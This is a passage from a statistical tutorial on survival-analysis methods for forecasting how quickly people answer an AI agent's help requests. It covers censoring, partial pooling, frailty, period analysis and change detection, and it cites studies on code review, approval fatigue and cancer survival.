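Suppose the baseline chance of a reply within 20 minutes is 40%, so 60% of requests are still unanswered. With a hazard ratio of 2, the unanswered share becomes 0.6² = 36%, so the chance of a reply rises to 64% rather than doubling to 80%.

Two studies from 2026 report hazard ratios for pull requests. Alam, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem*, examined Galaxy, a platform on which scientists build and run data analyses. They fitted a Cox model to the time before someone merged or closed a pull request, and treated those still open as censored. Of the 49,770 pull requests, 1,394 (2.8%) were still open. Censoring mattered much more for Galaxy's issues, which are reports of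 bugs and other needed work, because about a third of the 11,762 issues were still open.

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, an AI tool that comments on pull requests, in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* They modeled the time to merge for 643,272 pull requests, comparing those that Copilot reviewed with those it did not.

The table shows what each study's hazard ratios would do to a 40% chance, with everything else in the model unchanged.

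| Kind of pull request | Event | Hazard ratio | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy, written by a project member or owner | Merged or closed | 1.49 | 53% |
| Galaxy, marked as a draft | Merged or closed | 0.29 | 14% |
| Written by a person, reviewed by Copilot | Merged | 1.042 | 41% |
| Opened by a bot, reviewed by Copilot | Merged | 0.785 | 33% |

These ratios describe decisions about code, so they should not go into a forecast of replies, but they do illustrate how to read such numbers. A ratio of 0.785 means that the rate of merging falls by 21.5%, though Xu and colleagues describe it as a 21.5% lower likelihood of merging. At that lower rate, a 40% chance of merging falls by 7 percentage points, or about a sixth.

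The last two rows are also calculated as if nobody rejects a pull request. The study treats every unmerged pull request as censored, including those that someone closed. Rejection is a competing outcome, so estimating the actual chance of merging from the hazard ratio would also require the rejection rate.

A hazard ratio can be precise and still barely help with forecasting. With half a million merges, Xu and colleagues could distinguish a hazard ratio of 1.042 from 1. But their model correctly predicted which of two pull requests merged first only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

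### When the hazard ratio changes during the wait

The Cox model assumes that a hazard ratio stays the same throughout the wait. People's habits or the end of the working day can easily break this assumption. Suppose Ana tends to answer quickly or forget, with a hazard of 0.20 per minute for the first five minutes and 0.01 per minute after that, while Ben has a steady hazard of 0.05 per minute.

| Reply within | Ana | Ben |
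|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 63% | 22% |
| 24 minutes | 70% | 70% |
| 60 minutes | 79% | 95% |

Ana's hazard ratio is 4 at first and 0.2 later. A single figure between the two would be wrong at almost every moment and would hide that Ana is the better choice for a short wait and Ben for a long one. The log-rank test can also miss the difference, because Ana's early lead and Ben's later one partly cancel out.

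A plot can reveal the problem. If hazards are proportional, the curves of log(−log S(t)) for the two people stay the same distance apart. If they don't, the analyst has several options:

- Give each responder a separate baseline and share only the other hazard ratios, such as the one for urgency. Xu and colleagues did this for code repositories, so that each had its own pattern of merging.
- Estimate one hazard ratio for the first five minutes and another for the rest of the wait.
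- Use the discrete-time model and let the effect of the responder vary with the time since sending.

An accelerated-failure-time model rescales response times instead of multiplying the hazard. If Ana is twice as fast as Ben, her chance of replying within 15 minutes equals his chance within 30. When the hazard is constant, this is the same as a hazard ratio of 2. The models differ when some requests are never answered. If Ben never answers 30% of requests, doubling the speed leaves Ana's never-answered share at 30%, whereas doubling the hazard cuts it to 0.3², or 9%. The accelerated-failure-time model is more plausible for someone who reads messages sooner but ignores just as many.

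Survival forests drop both assumptions. A forest is a collection of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the log by facts such as responder or urgency, often choosing the split with the largest log-rank difference. A new request falls into one final group in each tree, and the forecast is the average of those groups' curves. A forest can find patterns nobody specified, such as a person who is quick only with permission requests. But every split leaves fewer requests in each group, so an agent with a few hundred requests will usually do better with a simpler model.

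### Responders with little history

A Cox model forecasts poorly for a colleague who has never replied. The likelihood is highest when that person's hazard ratio is zero, so two short waits without a reply are enough for the model to predict that they will never reply.

Partial pooling avoids the problem by starting from what is typical of other people and moving towards the individual's own record as it grows. The simplest version assumes that each person has a constant reply rate λ per minute, and that these rates vary between people according to a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. The average reply rate is then a/b. If a is 2 and b is 40 minutes, the average is 0.05 replies per minute, and the prior carries the same weight as two replies observed in 40 minutes of waiting.

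A reply after x minutes has a likelihood of λ × exp(−λx), and a timeout after x minutes has a likelihood of exp(−λx). Multiplying these over a person's whole record gives

λ^r × exp(−λw),

where r is the number of replies and w is the total time the agent has spent waiting for this person. Nothing else about the record enters. The gamma distribution is proportional to λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ), so multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with shape a + r and rate b + w. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty about λ, the chance of a reply within t minutes is

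1 − [(b + w) / (b + w + t)]^(a + r).

For a new responder, the chance of a reply within 30 minutes is 1 − (40/70)², or 67%. After two unanswered 10-minute waits, w is 20 and the chance falls to 1 − (60/90)², or 56%. The table compares these estimates with ones based only on the person's own record, which use r/w as the rate.

| Responder | Replies | Minutes of waiting | Own record alone | Partial pooling |
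|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 0 | None | 67% |
| Two unanswered 10-minute waits | 0 | 20 | 0% | 56% |
| Ben, from the ten-request log | 1 | 92 | 28% | 46% |
| Ana, from the ten-request log | 4 | 43 | 94% | 84% |

An analyst should estimate a and b from the other responders in the log, and can do so by choosing the pair that makes their records most probable. If responders are much alike, the fitted shape will be large and a newcomer's record will take longer to change the forecast.

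Only the total wait matters, so two silences of 10 minutes count the same as one of 20. This is reasonable if the rate is constant, but not if both requests went out at 22:00. Counting effective minutes corrects for this. If each minute at night counts as 0.01, the two silences add only 0.2 minutes to w, and the forecast for a daytime request stays at 67%.

The model also assumes that everyone replies eventually, so its forecast falls too slowly for someone who never will. After twenty unanswered 10-minute waits, it still gives a 21% chance of a reply within 30 minutes. If the agent instead starts with a 10% chance that a new colleague never answers its requests, the twenty unanswered waits raise that chance to 80% and lower the forecast to 4%. After only two unanswered waits, the forecast would be 44%, so the agent would still try the colleague again.

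Research on people's past replies supports using individual records. In their study of reply times on Twitter, Mahmud and colleagues also tested their models on questions from strangers, using each person's past replies to friends. Personal models scored 0.72 and a single model for everybody scored 0.41, so habits in one setting carried over to another. They compared only separate rates and a single shared rate, not a compromise between them.

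*Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests* (Khatoonabadi, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) found that in code review, a team's record is less informative than a person's. The study used data from 20 large open-source projects, collected in December 2022, before coding agents were common. Its models used up to 21 features to predict whether a first response would take less than a day, between a day and a week, or longer.

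For responses from maintainers, the people who run a project, the best model had an average AUC of 0.64. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The model did 29% better than a dummy classifier that always chose the most common class. Within projects, the maintainers' recent median response time ranked ninth in importance. It described the whole team, changed little within one project, and left out pull requests that nobody had answered. When the researchers trained the model on other projects, where teams differed more, median response time rose to fourth.

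Khatoonabadi and colleagues also predicted how soon the author of a pull request would respond to the maintainers' first feedback. This time the model used the individual's own past response time, which ranked third among the features. The AUC was also higher, at 0.69. The most important feature was how long the maintainers took to give feedback, and authors who waited longer for it also took longer to respond. An agent could test for the same pattern by recording how long it kept each person waiting before asking them for help.

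### Frailty

Some people will answer faster than others even after the model accounts for every recorded fact. Statisticians call this unrecorded difference frailty, a term from mortality research, where it described differences in risk between people of the same age. In a Cox model, frailty is an extra multiplier on each person's hazard. Statisticians often use a gamma distribution for it, and the simplest case is partial pooling with a constant rate.

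Mixing fast and slow responders makes the pooled hazard fall during the wait, even if each person's hazard is constant. Suppose half of an agent's requests go to someone with a hazard of 0.20 per minute and half to someone with a hazard of 0.01.

| Minutes of silence | Share of open requests with the fast person | Pooled hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.105 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.035 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 0.011 |

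Both people still answer as quickly as before, but the fast person has already answered most of their requests, so nearly all the open ones are with the slow person. Requests that will never be answered have the same effect, as an extreme case in which the hazard is zero.

After ten minutes of silence, the pooled curve gives a 20% chance of a reply in the next ten minutes. If the agent knows whom it asked, the right figure is 86% for the fast person and 10% for the slow one. The agent does not know whether a new colleague is fast or slow, so it should count the current silence as evidence when estimating w.

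Frailty can also make a constant effect appear to fade. Suppose marking a request urgent doubles every person's hazard, and reply rates follow the gamma distribution from the previous example. The pooled hazard ratio of urgent to routine requests starts at 2 but falls to 1.33 after 40 minutes, because quick people have already answered more of the urgent requests and those still open are with slower people. An analyst who sees a shrinking hazard ratio should add a frailty term before concluding that people lose interest in urgent requests.

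### Choosing whom to ask

The best evidence that such models can improve an agent's choices comes from questions sent to strangers on Twitter. In *Recommending Targeted Strangers from Whom to Solicit Information on Social Media*, Mahmud, Zhou and colleagues (2014) first had human operators pick people who seemed likely to know the answer, such as travellers at an airport, and between 31% and 42% replied. For comparison, they sent questions about the weather, public safety and education to people chosen at random. Only 16 of 466 (3.4%) replied, and Twitter temporarily suspended all three accounts that had sent the questions.

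The researchers then tested a model in live use. For each of two topics, they found 500 people who appeared able to answer. They asked 100 chosen at random and another 100 chosen by the model from the remaining 400, then waited 48 hours for replies.

| Question | Chosen at random | Chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time at airport security | 29% | 66% |
| Opinion of a product | 26% | 60% |

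Everyone had the same 48 hours to answer, so response rates can be fairly compared without adjustment. Many agents would also have two of the features that distinguished people who replied from those who didn't in all three of the researchers' datasets. One was the share of past direct questions the person had answered, which counts silences as well as replies. The other was the time since the person's last post, a sign of whether they were around.

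People making the same judgement did worse than a coin toss. Crowd workers who read a user's posts and guessed whether that user had replied were right 29% of the time, or 38% if they also saw the profile.

The model favoured active users, about whom it had the most data. Mahmud and colleagues considered this a limitation and were looking for ways to identify promising people who posted less. An agent that always asks the person with the best forecast will likewise keep sending requests to the same few people.

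### Urgency as a predictor and as a cause

An agent can use an urgency label to forecast replies without knowing why people answer urgent requests faster. But it needs to know why when deciding whether to mark a request urgent. The label may reflect the agent's own judgement about which problems matter, and it may also determine which channel the request goes through or who receives it.

Suppose an on-call engineer answers 80% of requests within 10 minutes and other colleagues answer 30%, whether the requests are labeled urgent or routine. The agent sends the engineer 90 of its 100 urgent requests but only 10 of its 100 routine ones.

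| | Urgent | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by the on-call engineer | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 |
| Answered by other colleagues | 3 of 10 | 27 of 90 |
| Total | 75% | 35% |

The label is a good predictor because it indicates who probably received the request, but adding it to a request for another colleague would leave the chance at 30%. Including the responder in the model removes the label's false effect in this case. The log should also record the channel, since phone alerts and emails differ in ways the label doesn't capture.

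People may respond quickly to requests labeled urgent because the underlying problem is serious, and would have done so without the label. Khatoonabadi and colleagues wrote that urgency might be strongly associated with response times but was hard to measure, and their models did not include it.

Several labels in the Galaxy study predict outcomes without necessarily causing them. Issues with a bug label had a hazard ratio of 1.31 for being closed, but issues with any label at all had a ratio of 0.87. Merged pull requests for which someone had requested a reviewer took a median of 0.64 days, compared with 0.28 for the rest. This is probably because developers request a reviewer when a change needs careful checking, not because the request slows people down. Alam and colleagues present these results as associations, not causes.

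Some of their covariates also changed while an issue was open. Developers can add a milestone, which assigns an issue to a planned release, long after someone has reported the issue, so a forecast made at the start can't use it. Reminders cause the same problem in a log of help requests. The agent sends more reminders the longer a request stays open, so a model that uses the final count will make reminders appear to slow people down. In the discrete-time model, each reminder should count only in the intervals after the agent sent it.

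An agent can test whether the urgent label speeds up replies by choosing the label at random for requests that could honestly carry either one, while keeping the person, channel and timeout the same. If the label raises the hazard of a reply by half, about 190 replies would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Labelling requests urgent when they are not would be misleading and could teach people to ignore the label.

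Changing the wording of a request may be more useful. Among the Galaxy issues, the hazard ratio was 1.21 for those that mentioned an error, 1.16 for those with a block of code and 1.10 for those with information on reproducing the problem. These too are associations, but people plausibly act sooner on a specific request.

### Asking several people at once

If three people each have a 40% chance of replying within 20 minutes, and their replies are independent, the chance that at least one replies is

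1 − 0.6³ = 78%.

Colleagues are rarely independent, because they share meetings, holidays and working hours. Suppose the three are in the same meeting half of the time, when none of them replies, and each has an 80% chance of replying otherwise. Each person's overall chance is still 40%, but the chance of at least one reply is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) = 50%.

Silence is also more informative in this case. If nobody has replied after 20 minutes, the chance that all three are in the meeting rises from 50% to 99%. Asking a fourth person from the same meeting would then be pointless, but someone on another team might answer straight away.

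How much this matters depends on what the agent needs. *Optimizing The Selection of Strangers To Answer Questions in Social Media* (Mahmud, Zhou and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a question with one checkable answer, where further replies add nothing, from a request for opinions, where several are useful. The expected number of replies from the three colleagues is 3 × 0.4, or 1.2, whether or not they share meetings. That average may be enough for an agent collecting opinions, but an agent seeking permission to continue needs to estimate the chance of at least one reply, which depends heavily on the correlation.

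To allow for a shared cause such as a meeting, the agent can average the cases with and without it, as it would for one person's calendar. It can also treat each group message as one request, with the first reply from anyone as the event. The Kaplan–Meier curve for these requests already reflects the correlation between people's replies and any tendency to leave a question for someone else, but it applies only to that group.

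Group messages can also distort the individual curves. If Ana replies after 4 minutes, Ben has no reason to answer. Recording his wait as censored at 4 minutes assumes he was as likely to reply later as on any other occasion, but Ana's quick reply suggests the team was not in a meeting, so Ben was probably free too. The waits that remain open come mostly from times when everyone was busy, so a curve built from them would underestimate how often Ben replies when the agent asks him alone.

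## When people's answering habits change

A forecast built from last year's requests relies on people still answering as they did then. Someone who takes on a second project, or grows tired of the agent's questions, may answer more slowly. Statisticians call this change non-stationarity. For help requests, it means that the hazard changes over calendar time for requests with the same responder, hour, urgency and minutes of silence so far.

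The overall reply rate can also change when nobody's habits do. Suppose Ana answers 80% of requests within an hour and Ben answers 30%. If the agent sends 70% of its requests to Ana one month and 30% the next, with the rest going to Ben, its overall rate falls from 65% to 45%. A model that includes the responder already accounts for this. The nightly drop in replies doesn't count as non-stationarity here either, because it repeats every day and the model can include the hour of the request.

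### Why the newest records look too fast

The obvious response to changing habits is to use only recent requests, but this can introduce a new error. Suppose an agent sends 20 requests at noon every day. People answer ten of them after one hour and the other ten after five days, so the true average is 60.5 hours. At midnight on the seventh day, an analyst averages the replies to that week's requests. All 70 quick replies have arrived, but only the first two days' requests are old enough to have received their slow ones. The average is

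(70 × 1 + 20 × 120) / 90 = 27.4 hours.

An analyst who compared this figure with a correct one from last year would conclude that people had become more than twice as fast. Like any average of answered requests, it leaves out the slow replies, but here they are missing because they haven't arrived yet, not because a timeout removed them.

Keeping the 50 open requests in the log as censored removes the error. At one hour, 70 of the 140 requests in the risk set get a reply, so the Kaplan–Meier curve falls to 50%. At five days, only 20 requests remain in the risk set, and all 20 get a reply, so the curve falls to zero. The average wait from this curve is 60.5 hours.

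Epidemiologists face a harder version of the problem early in an outbreak, because patients enter their data only after symptoms appear. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) call this right truncation in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*. They cite an analysis of COVID-19 cases from early 2020 in which correcting for it raised the average time from infection to symptoms from 3.49 to 4.69 days. The correction also raised the quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14. An agent avoids truncation if it logs each request when it sends it, rather than only when a reply arrives.

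Sorting replies by the day they arrive causes a related error. Suppose the agent increases its requests from 20 a day to 100, with the same mix of quick and slow replies. For the next five days, each day brings 50 quick replies but only ten slow ones, because the slow ones answer requests from before the increase. The average delay among arriving replies drops to about 21 hours, although everyone answers as before. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in advertising, where a change in traffic alters the delays among newly arrived purchases. Its method corrects for this by weighting each possible delay by the number of purchases expected from clicks of that age.

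A simpler remedy is to leave out the latest dates or mark them as unreliable, as *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* suggests for infection data. To estimate the chance of a reply within five days, the agent would drop every request sent in the last five days, answered or not. In *MTL-MHOL* (2026), another paper on advertising, a click without a purchase counts as a "no" for a given period only after the whole period has passed. An agent that adopts this rule should wait just as long before counting answered requests.

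A forecast that leaves out the latest dates is correct for people's habits as they were several days ago. Li and colleagues describe a choice between recent but incomplete data and complete but outdated data.

### Period analysis

Period analysis, which Brenner and Gefeller introduced in 1996 for cancer survival, largely avoids this choice. The analyst picks a recent calendar window and counts only the part of each request's wait that falls inside it.

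Suppose the agent sends 100 requests every morning and waits up to three days for a reply to each. Through day 10, an open request has a 0.5 chance of getting a reply each day. On day 11, the chance drops to 0.2. At the end of that day, an analyst uses only day 11 as the window.

| Requests sent on | Days already waited | Open at the start of day 11 | Replies on day 11 | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
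| Day 11 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Day 10 | 1 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Day 9 | 2 | 25 | 5 | 20% |

The newest requests give the chance of a reply on the first day of a wait, and the older ones give the chances for the second and third days. The estimated chance of a reply within three days is therefore

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 48.8%,

which is correct for requests sent from now on if the new rate lasts. The other methods are far off at this point.

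| Data used at the end of day 11 | Chance of a reply within three days |
|---|---|
| Records up to day 10 | 87.5% |
| All records, with open requests censored | 85% |
| Requests sent on day 9, the latest with three full days | 80% |
| Waiting time on day 11 only | 48.8% |

Censoring the open requests doesn't help here because the Kaplan–Meier curve still averages ten days of requests from before the change with one day from after it. An analyst who waited for a full three-day record of requests sent after the change would have no estimate until the end of day 13.

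The older requests need delayed entry, also called left truncation, which means that a request joins the risk set only from the length of wait it had reached when the window opened. If the agent sent a request at calendar time a, and the window runs from u to v, the request enters at a wait of

max(0, u − a)

and leaves when it gets a reply, when it times out, or at a wait of v − a, whichever comes first. The risk set at wait t contains only requests that have entered and not yet left. The Kaplan–Meier formula is otherwise unchanged.

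Without delayed entry, the analyst would treat all 175 requests as if they had been observed since they were sent. The 75 older ones would count as unanswered on the first day of their wait, while the 125 requests from the same mornings that got earlier replies would be left out. The three shares answered would be 20/175, 10/75 and 5/25, and the forecast would be 39% instead of 48.8%. *Prevalent cases in observational studies of cancer survival* describes the same error in medicine, where it makes survival look better than it is.

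*Long-term cancer patient survival achieved by the end of the 20th century* (Brenner and Hakulinen, 2001) compares period analysis with two older methods, using data from Finland's national cancer registry. The older methods are cohort analysis, which uses only patients diagnosed long enough ago for full follow-up, and complete analysis, which adds newer patients as censored cases. The survival figures exclude deaths from other causes.

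| Survival | Cohort | Complete | Period, 1995–1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 20 years | 41% | 52% | 62% |
| Prostate cancer, 5 years | 64% | 69% | 73% |
| Lung cancer, 20 years | 3% | 4% | 4% |

The methods agree for lung cancer because survival had barely changed. Patients with the other two cancers were living longer, so the estimates differ. The gaps are larger for longer follow-up because the older methods rely on deaths from many years earlier. Brenner and Hakulinen also compared past estimates with what later happened to patients diagnosed at the time. Where survival was improving, even period analysis had underestimated it, but by much less than the other methods.

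A short window can leave very few requests at the start of the curve. If the agent sent only one request during the window and got a reply after two minutes, the estimated S(t) falls to zero at two minutes and stays there, even if 30 older requests were still open later in the window. Widening the window until the early risk sets are reasonably large prevents this. The window should also cover whole weeks, so that weekends make up their usual share of the data.

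### What a composite curve assumes

A period curve does not describe the wait of any actual request. *Point*, a commentary on study design in epidemiology, notes that the reconstructed experience differs from that of any group followed from the beginning. The same is true of life expectancy. Brenner and Hakulinen point out that the usual figure combines one year's death rates for people of all ages, because following everyone born that year would take a lifetime.

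For help requests, the curve assumes that the current hazard depends on how long a request has been open, not on when the agent sent it. This assumption fails if people clear new messages first and abandon their old backlog. It can also fail because people's earlier habits determined which requests are still open.

Suppose that 10% of the requests in the previous example would never get a reply, and the daily chances of 0.5 and 0.2 apply only to the other 90%. Because people replied faster before day 11, they have already answered many of the requests that could get a reply. The requests that never will therefore make up a larger share of the older open ones than they would at the new rate. On day 11, people answer 18 of 100 new requests, 9 of the 55 that are a day old, and on average 4.5 of the 32.5 that are two days old. The period forecast is 41%, which is too low, since the true figure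 for new requests is 0.9 × 48.8%, or 44%. If people had sped up instead, the period forecast would be too high. In both cases, the error disappears once every open request dates from after the change.

### Updating only the baseline

A recent window may contain too few replies to estimate separate effects for responder and urgency. In *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions*, Booth, Riley and colleagues (2020) instead fit a Cox model to the full record, keep its hazard ratios fixed, and re-estimate only the baseline hazard from a recent window with delayed entry.

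They tested the method on 48,861 people with colon cancer diagnosed between 1996 and 2005. The full record contained 12,040 deaths from the cancer, and a window covering the last two years contained 2,900. Fitting the whole model to the window alone roughly doubled the standard errors of the predictors' effects, as expected with about a quarter of the deaths. For new patients diagnosed in 2006, the Cox model fitted to the full record underestimated ten-year survival by 5.1 percentage points. The recalibrated model and the model fitted to the window alone both reduced the error to about 3 points. *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* extends the approach to competing endings.

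An agent could use a year of requests to estimate that urgency raises the hazard of an answer by half, then use the last four weeks to estimate how quickly people answer in general. This works when a whole team gets busier. If only one person, Ana, has slowed down, the method attributes part of her slowdown to everyone else, so the agent needs a separate recent baseline for her.

Period analysis can't help an agent that joined a team three days ago, because no request to that team has been open long enough to provide data on the fourth day of a wait. *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays* (Shikuri and Fujisawa, 2025) addresses short follow-up by fitting a model to a related group with full records and transferring some of its estimates to the new group. The agent could similarly borrow the late part of another team's curve and adjust its level using the new team's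 first three days of data. The forecast for later days then assumes that the two teams' curves have the same shape.

### How quickly to forget old data

Shortening the window of past requests makes the forecast more current but noisier. The noise depends on how many replies the window contains, since an estimated hazard has a relative standard error of about 1/√(replies). With nine replies, the standard error is about a third of the estimate, even if the window contains a thousand requests.

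Suppose the hazard falls by 1% a day and the agent gets five replies a day. The data in a window of W days are on average W/2 days old, so the estimate is about W/2 percent too high. The estimate also has random error because it is based on only about 5W replies. The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the two errors' squares.

| Window | Replies | Error from stale data | Error from noise | Total |
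|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 35 | 3.5% | 17% | 17% |
| 14 days | 70 | 7% | 12% | 14% |
| 28 days | 140 | 14% | 8% | 16% |
| 56 days | 280 | 28% | 6% | 29% |

If g is the daily change in the hazard as a fraction and r is the number of replies a day, the best window satisfies

W³ = 2 / (r × g²).

The formula gives a window of about 16 days here. An agent with eight times as many replies should use a window half as long. A single setting won't suit every responder, because someone who gets two requests a week needs a much longer window than someone who gets twenty a day.

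Exponential down-weighting reduces the influence of older data gradually, whereas a window drops it all at once. Data that are k days old get a weight of λ^k, where λ is slightly below 1. *QueryMarket* (2026), a paper on buying data for a model that updates continuously, gives the effective memory as 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 days when λ is 0.95. For a survival curve, the weights must apply to both the replies and the risk set, and each part of a wait gets the weight for the calendar day on which it took place. Weighting only the replies would lower the estimated hazard.

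The effective number of replies, the number of equally weighted replies that would give the same noise, is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If exponential weighting multiplies each reply's weight by λ every day and r replies arrive daily, the effective sample size over a long period is r × (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). When λ is 0.95, that is 39 days' worth of replies, with an average age of 19 days. A window that weights the last 39 days equally has the same number of replies and the same average age, so the two methods handle a steady drift about equally well. They differ after a sudden change in habits. Ten days after the change, new replies make up 26% of the window but 40% of the exponential weight. After 39 days, the window contains only new replies, while 14% of the exponential weight is still on old ones.

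Down-weighting also works with the gamma model for responders with little history. Each day, the agent multiplies a person's count of replies and their total waiting time by λ. In the earlier example, Ana's four replies in 43 minutes gave an 84% chance of a reply within 30 minutes, compared with 67% for a new responder. If the agent sends her nothing for 60 days and λ is 0.95, her forecast falls to 69%. This is sensible if habits change, since a two-month-old record is weak evidence of her current workload.

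A third approach includes the drift in the model. The analyst gives each week its own effect in the discrete-time model and assumes that this effect equals the previous week's plus a random step with standard deviation σ. The estimate for a week with few replies then stays close to those of neighbouring weeks, and more replies allow it to move further away. A large σ makes the model behave like a short window, and σ = 0 gives the whole log equal weight. The analyst can estimate σ from the log instead of choosing λ by hand. But a model with small, regular steps adapts slowly to an abrupt change, such as a responder moving to another team.

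### Testing for a change before the outcomes are in

To check whether people have slowed down, the agent can compare the number of recent replies with the number the old hazard rate predicts. Each open request adds to the prediction for every minute it has waited, so the agent can run the test without knowing the request's final outcome.

Suppose the old hazard was 0.05 per minute during working hours, and last week's requests were open for a total of 400 working minutes. At that rate, you would expect 400 × 0.05 = 20 replies, but only 11 arrived. If the hazard had not changed, the chance of getting 11 or fewer replies would be about 2%.

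The same numbers can test for a change of a particular size. If N replies arrived and the old hazard predicts E, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a hazard multiplied by ρ is

N × ln ρ + (1 − ρ) × E.

For a halved hazard, this is 11 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × 20 = 2.4, so the data are about 11 times as probable under the halved hazard as under the old one. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) gives a more general formula that also allows the hazard to change shape.

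An agent that runs such a test every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart handles continuous checking by keeping a running total of the evidence and raising an alarm when the total crosses a limit. To detect a halved hazard, the chart adds half of that minute's old hazard for each minute a request stays open and subtracts ln 2, or 0.69, for each reply. The total resets to zero whenever it falls below zero, so a long period of normal replies can't hide a later slowdown.

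If five requests stay open through 20 silent minutes, the chart's total rises by 5 × 20 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 before any of the five outcomes is known. However, the chart treats the requests as independent, and a shared cause such as a meeting can leave several unanswered at once. To allow for this, the old hazard should come from a model that includes the hour, the calendar, the responder and the urgency. With such a model, a change in the mix of requests won't cause an alarm either.

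These charts come from hospital monitoring, where the event is usually a death or a failed implant and the aim is to detect an increase. Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues (2023), in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R*, describe two versions that test different kinds of change:

- The BK-CUSUM looks for a change that affects every open case from a certain date. It would suit a responder who has become busier, because the older requests slow down too.
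- The CGR-CUSUM looks for a change that affects only cases that begin after a certain point. It would suit a new way of wording requests, which can't affect those already sent.

The BK-CUSUM also requires the analyst to guess the size of the change in advance. Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, showed that a wrong guess can greatly delay detection. Their chart estimates the size from the data, but the estimate is unstable after only a few events.

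The analyst can set the alarm limit by repeatedly simulating requests from the old model and choosing a limit that gives a false alarm in, for example, 5% of simulated years. A lower limit finds real changes sooner but causes more false alarms. After an alarm, the last time the total was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began, and the agent can start its recent window there.

### When the agent's own requests cause the change

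People may answer less because the agent has already asked them so much. If the agent doubled its requests next week, an estimate based on a window of past data would not account for this effect.

In the British survey panel that Kostadintcheva and colleagues studied, 51% of the 27,127 people invited ignored the first invitation. Among those who answered it and received another, 28% ignored the second. The risk of ignoring an invitation then fell further and settled at about 8%.

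A rising reply rate looks like the opposite of fatigue, but it can occur even if nobody's habits change. People differ in how willing they are to answer, which statisticians call frailty, and the least willing drop out of the calculation first. An agent's record can mislead in the same way if the agent stops asking people who don't answer. The average reply rate among those it still asks can rise even if each of them is becoming less responsive.

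The panel study found that people's experience of the previous survey predicted whether they answered the next one. At the third invitation, the predicted risk of no response was 20% for members who hadn't enjoyed all of the previous survey and 15% for those who had. Longer surveys also predicted more nonresponse, after allowing for how long each individual took. But a longer gap between invitations predicted a higher risk, 19% after more than 112 days compared with 15% after fewer than 30. These are associations, and the shortest gap in the study was four days, so they don't show how someone reacts to dozens of questions in one afternoon.

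Evidence on coding agents covers those higher frequencies, but most of it concerns how carefully people answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw a single clearly dangerous command in place of one of the prompts in their session. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline therefore compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

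Fatigue can make a reply less informative while the chance of getting one stays high. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading may even answer faster, which would raise the hazard (the rate at which pending requests get answered). In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, and the study warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. An agent that monitors its log should look into it when approvals suddenly speed up, as well as when they slow down.

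People also turn off requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and some users had chosen this to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. With such rules, the routine prompts that people used to approve at once disappear from the log, so the remaining prompts may get slower answers even if the user's habits haven't changed.

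The best evidence on how people's response times change comes from pull requests. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, the median time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews.

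The slowdown is consistent with fatigue, but Yu and colleagues say it could also reflect a growing backlog, lower priority for agents' work or a change in when pull requests arrived. The data include only completed reviews, so they don't show whether more pull requests went unreviewed. Ordering reviews by date also tends to put slow ones in the later half, because they finish later. This probably explains only a small part of the increase, since the delays last hours and the records span up to 178 days.

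To look for fatigue in its own log, an agent can add the number of requests each person received in the past day and week to the discrete-time model. The model should also include calendar time, so that a general slowdown isn't mistaken for an effect of the requests. It should compare each person with themselves over time, because the people who receive the most requests may be those who answer most readily. Even then, the agent may send more questions on days when a project is going badly and everyone is busy. Holding back non-urgent questions on randomly chosen days would separate the effect of fatigue from that of busyness.

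Once the agent has an estimate, it can calculate how much each question reduces the chance of a reply to later ones. Suppose someone's hazard of replying is 0.10 per minute for the first request of the day and falls by 10% with each further request. The chance of a reply within ten minutes is 63% for the first request, 48% for the fifth and 32% for the tenth. If the tenth request is the important one, dropping five trivial questions earlier in the day would raise the chance of a reply to it from 32% to 48%.

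## How to check a forecast when many outcomes are hidden

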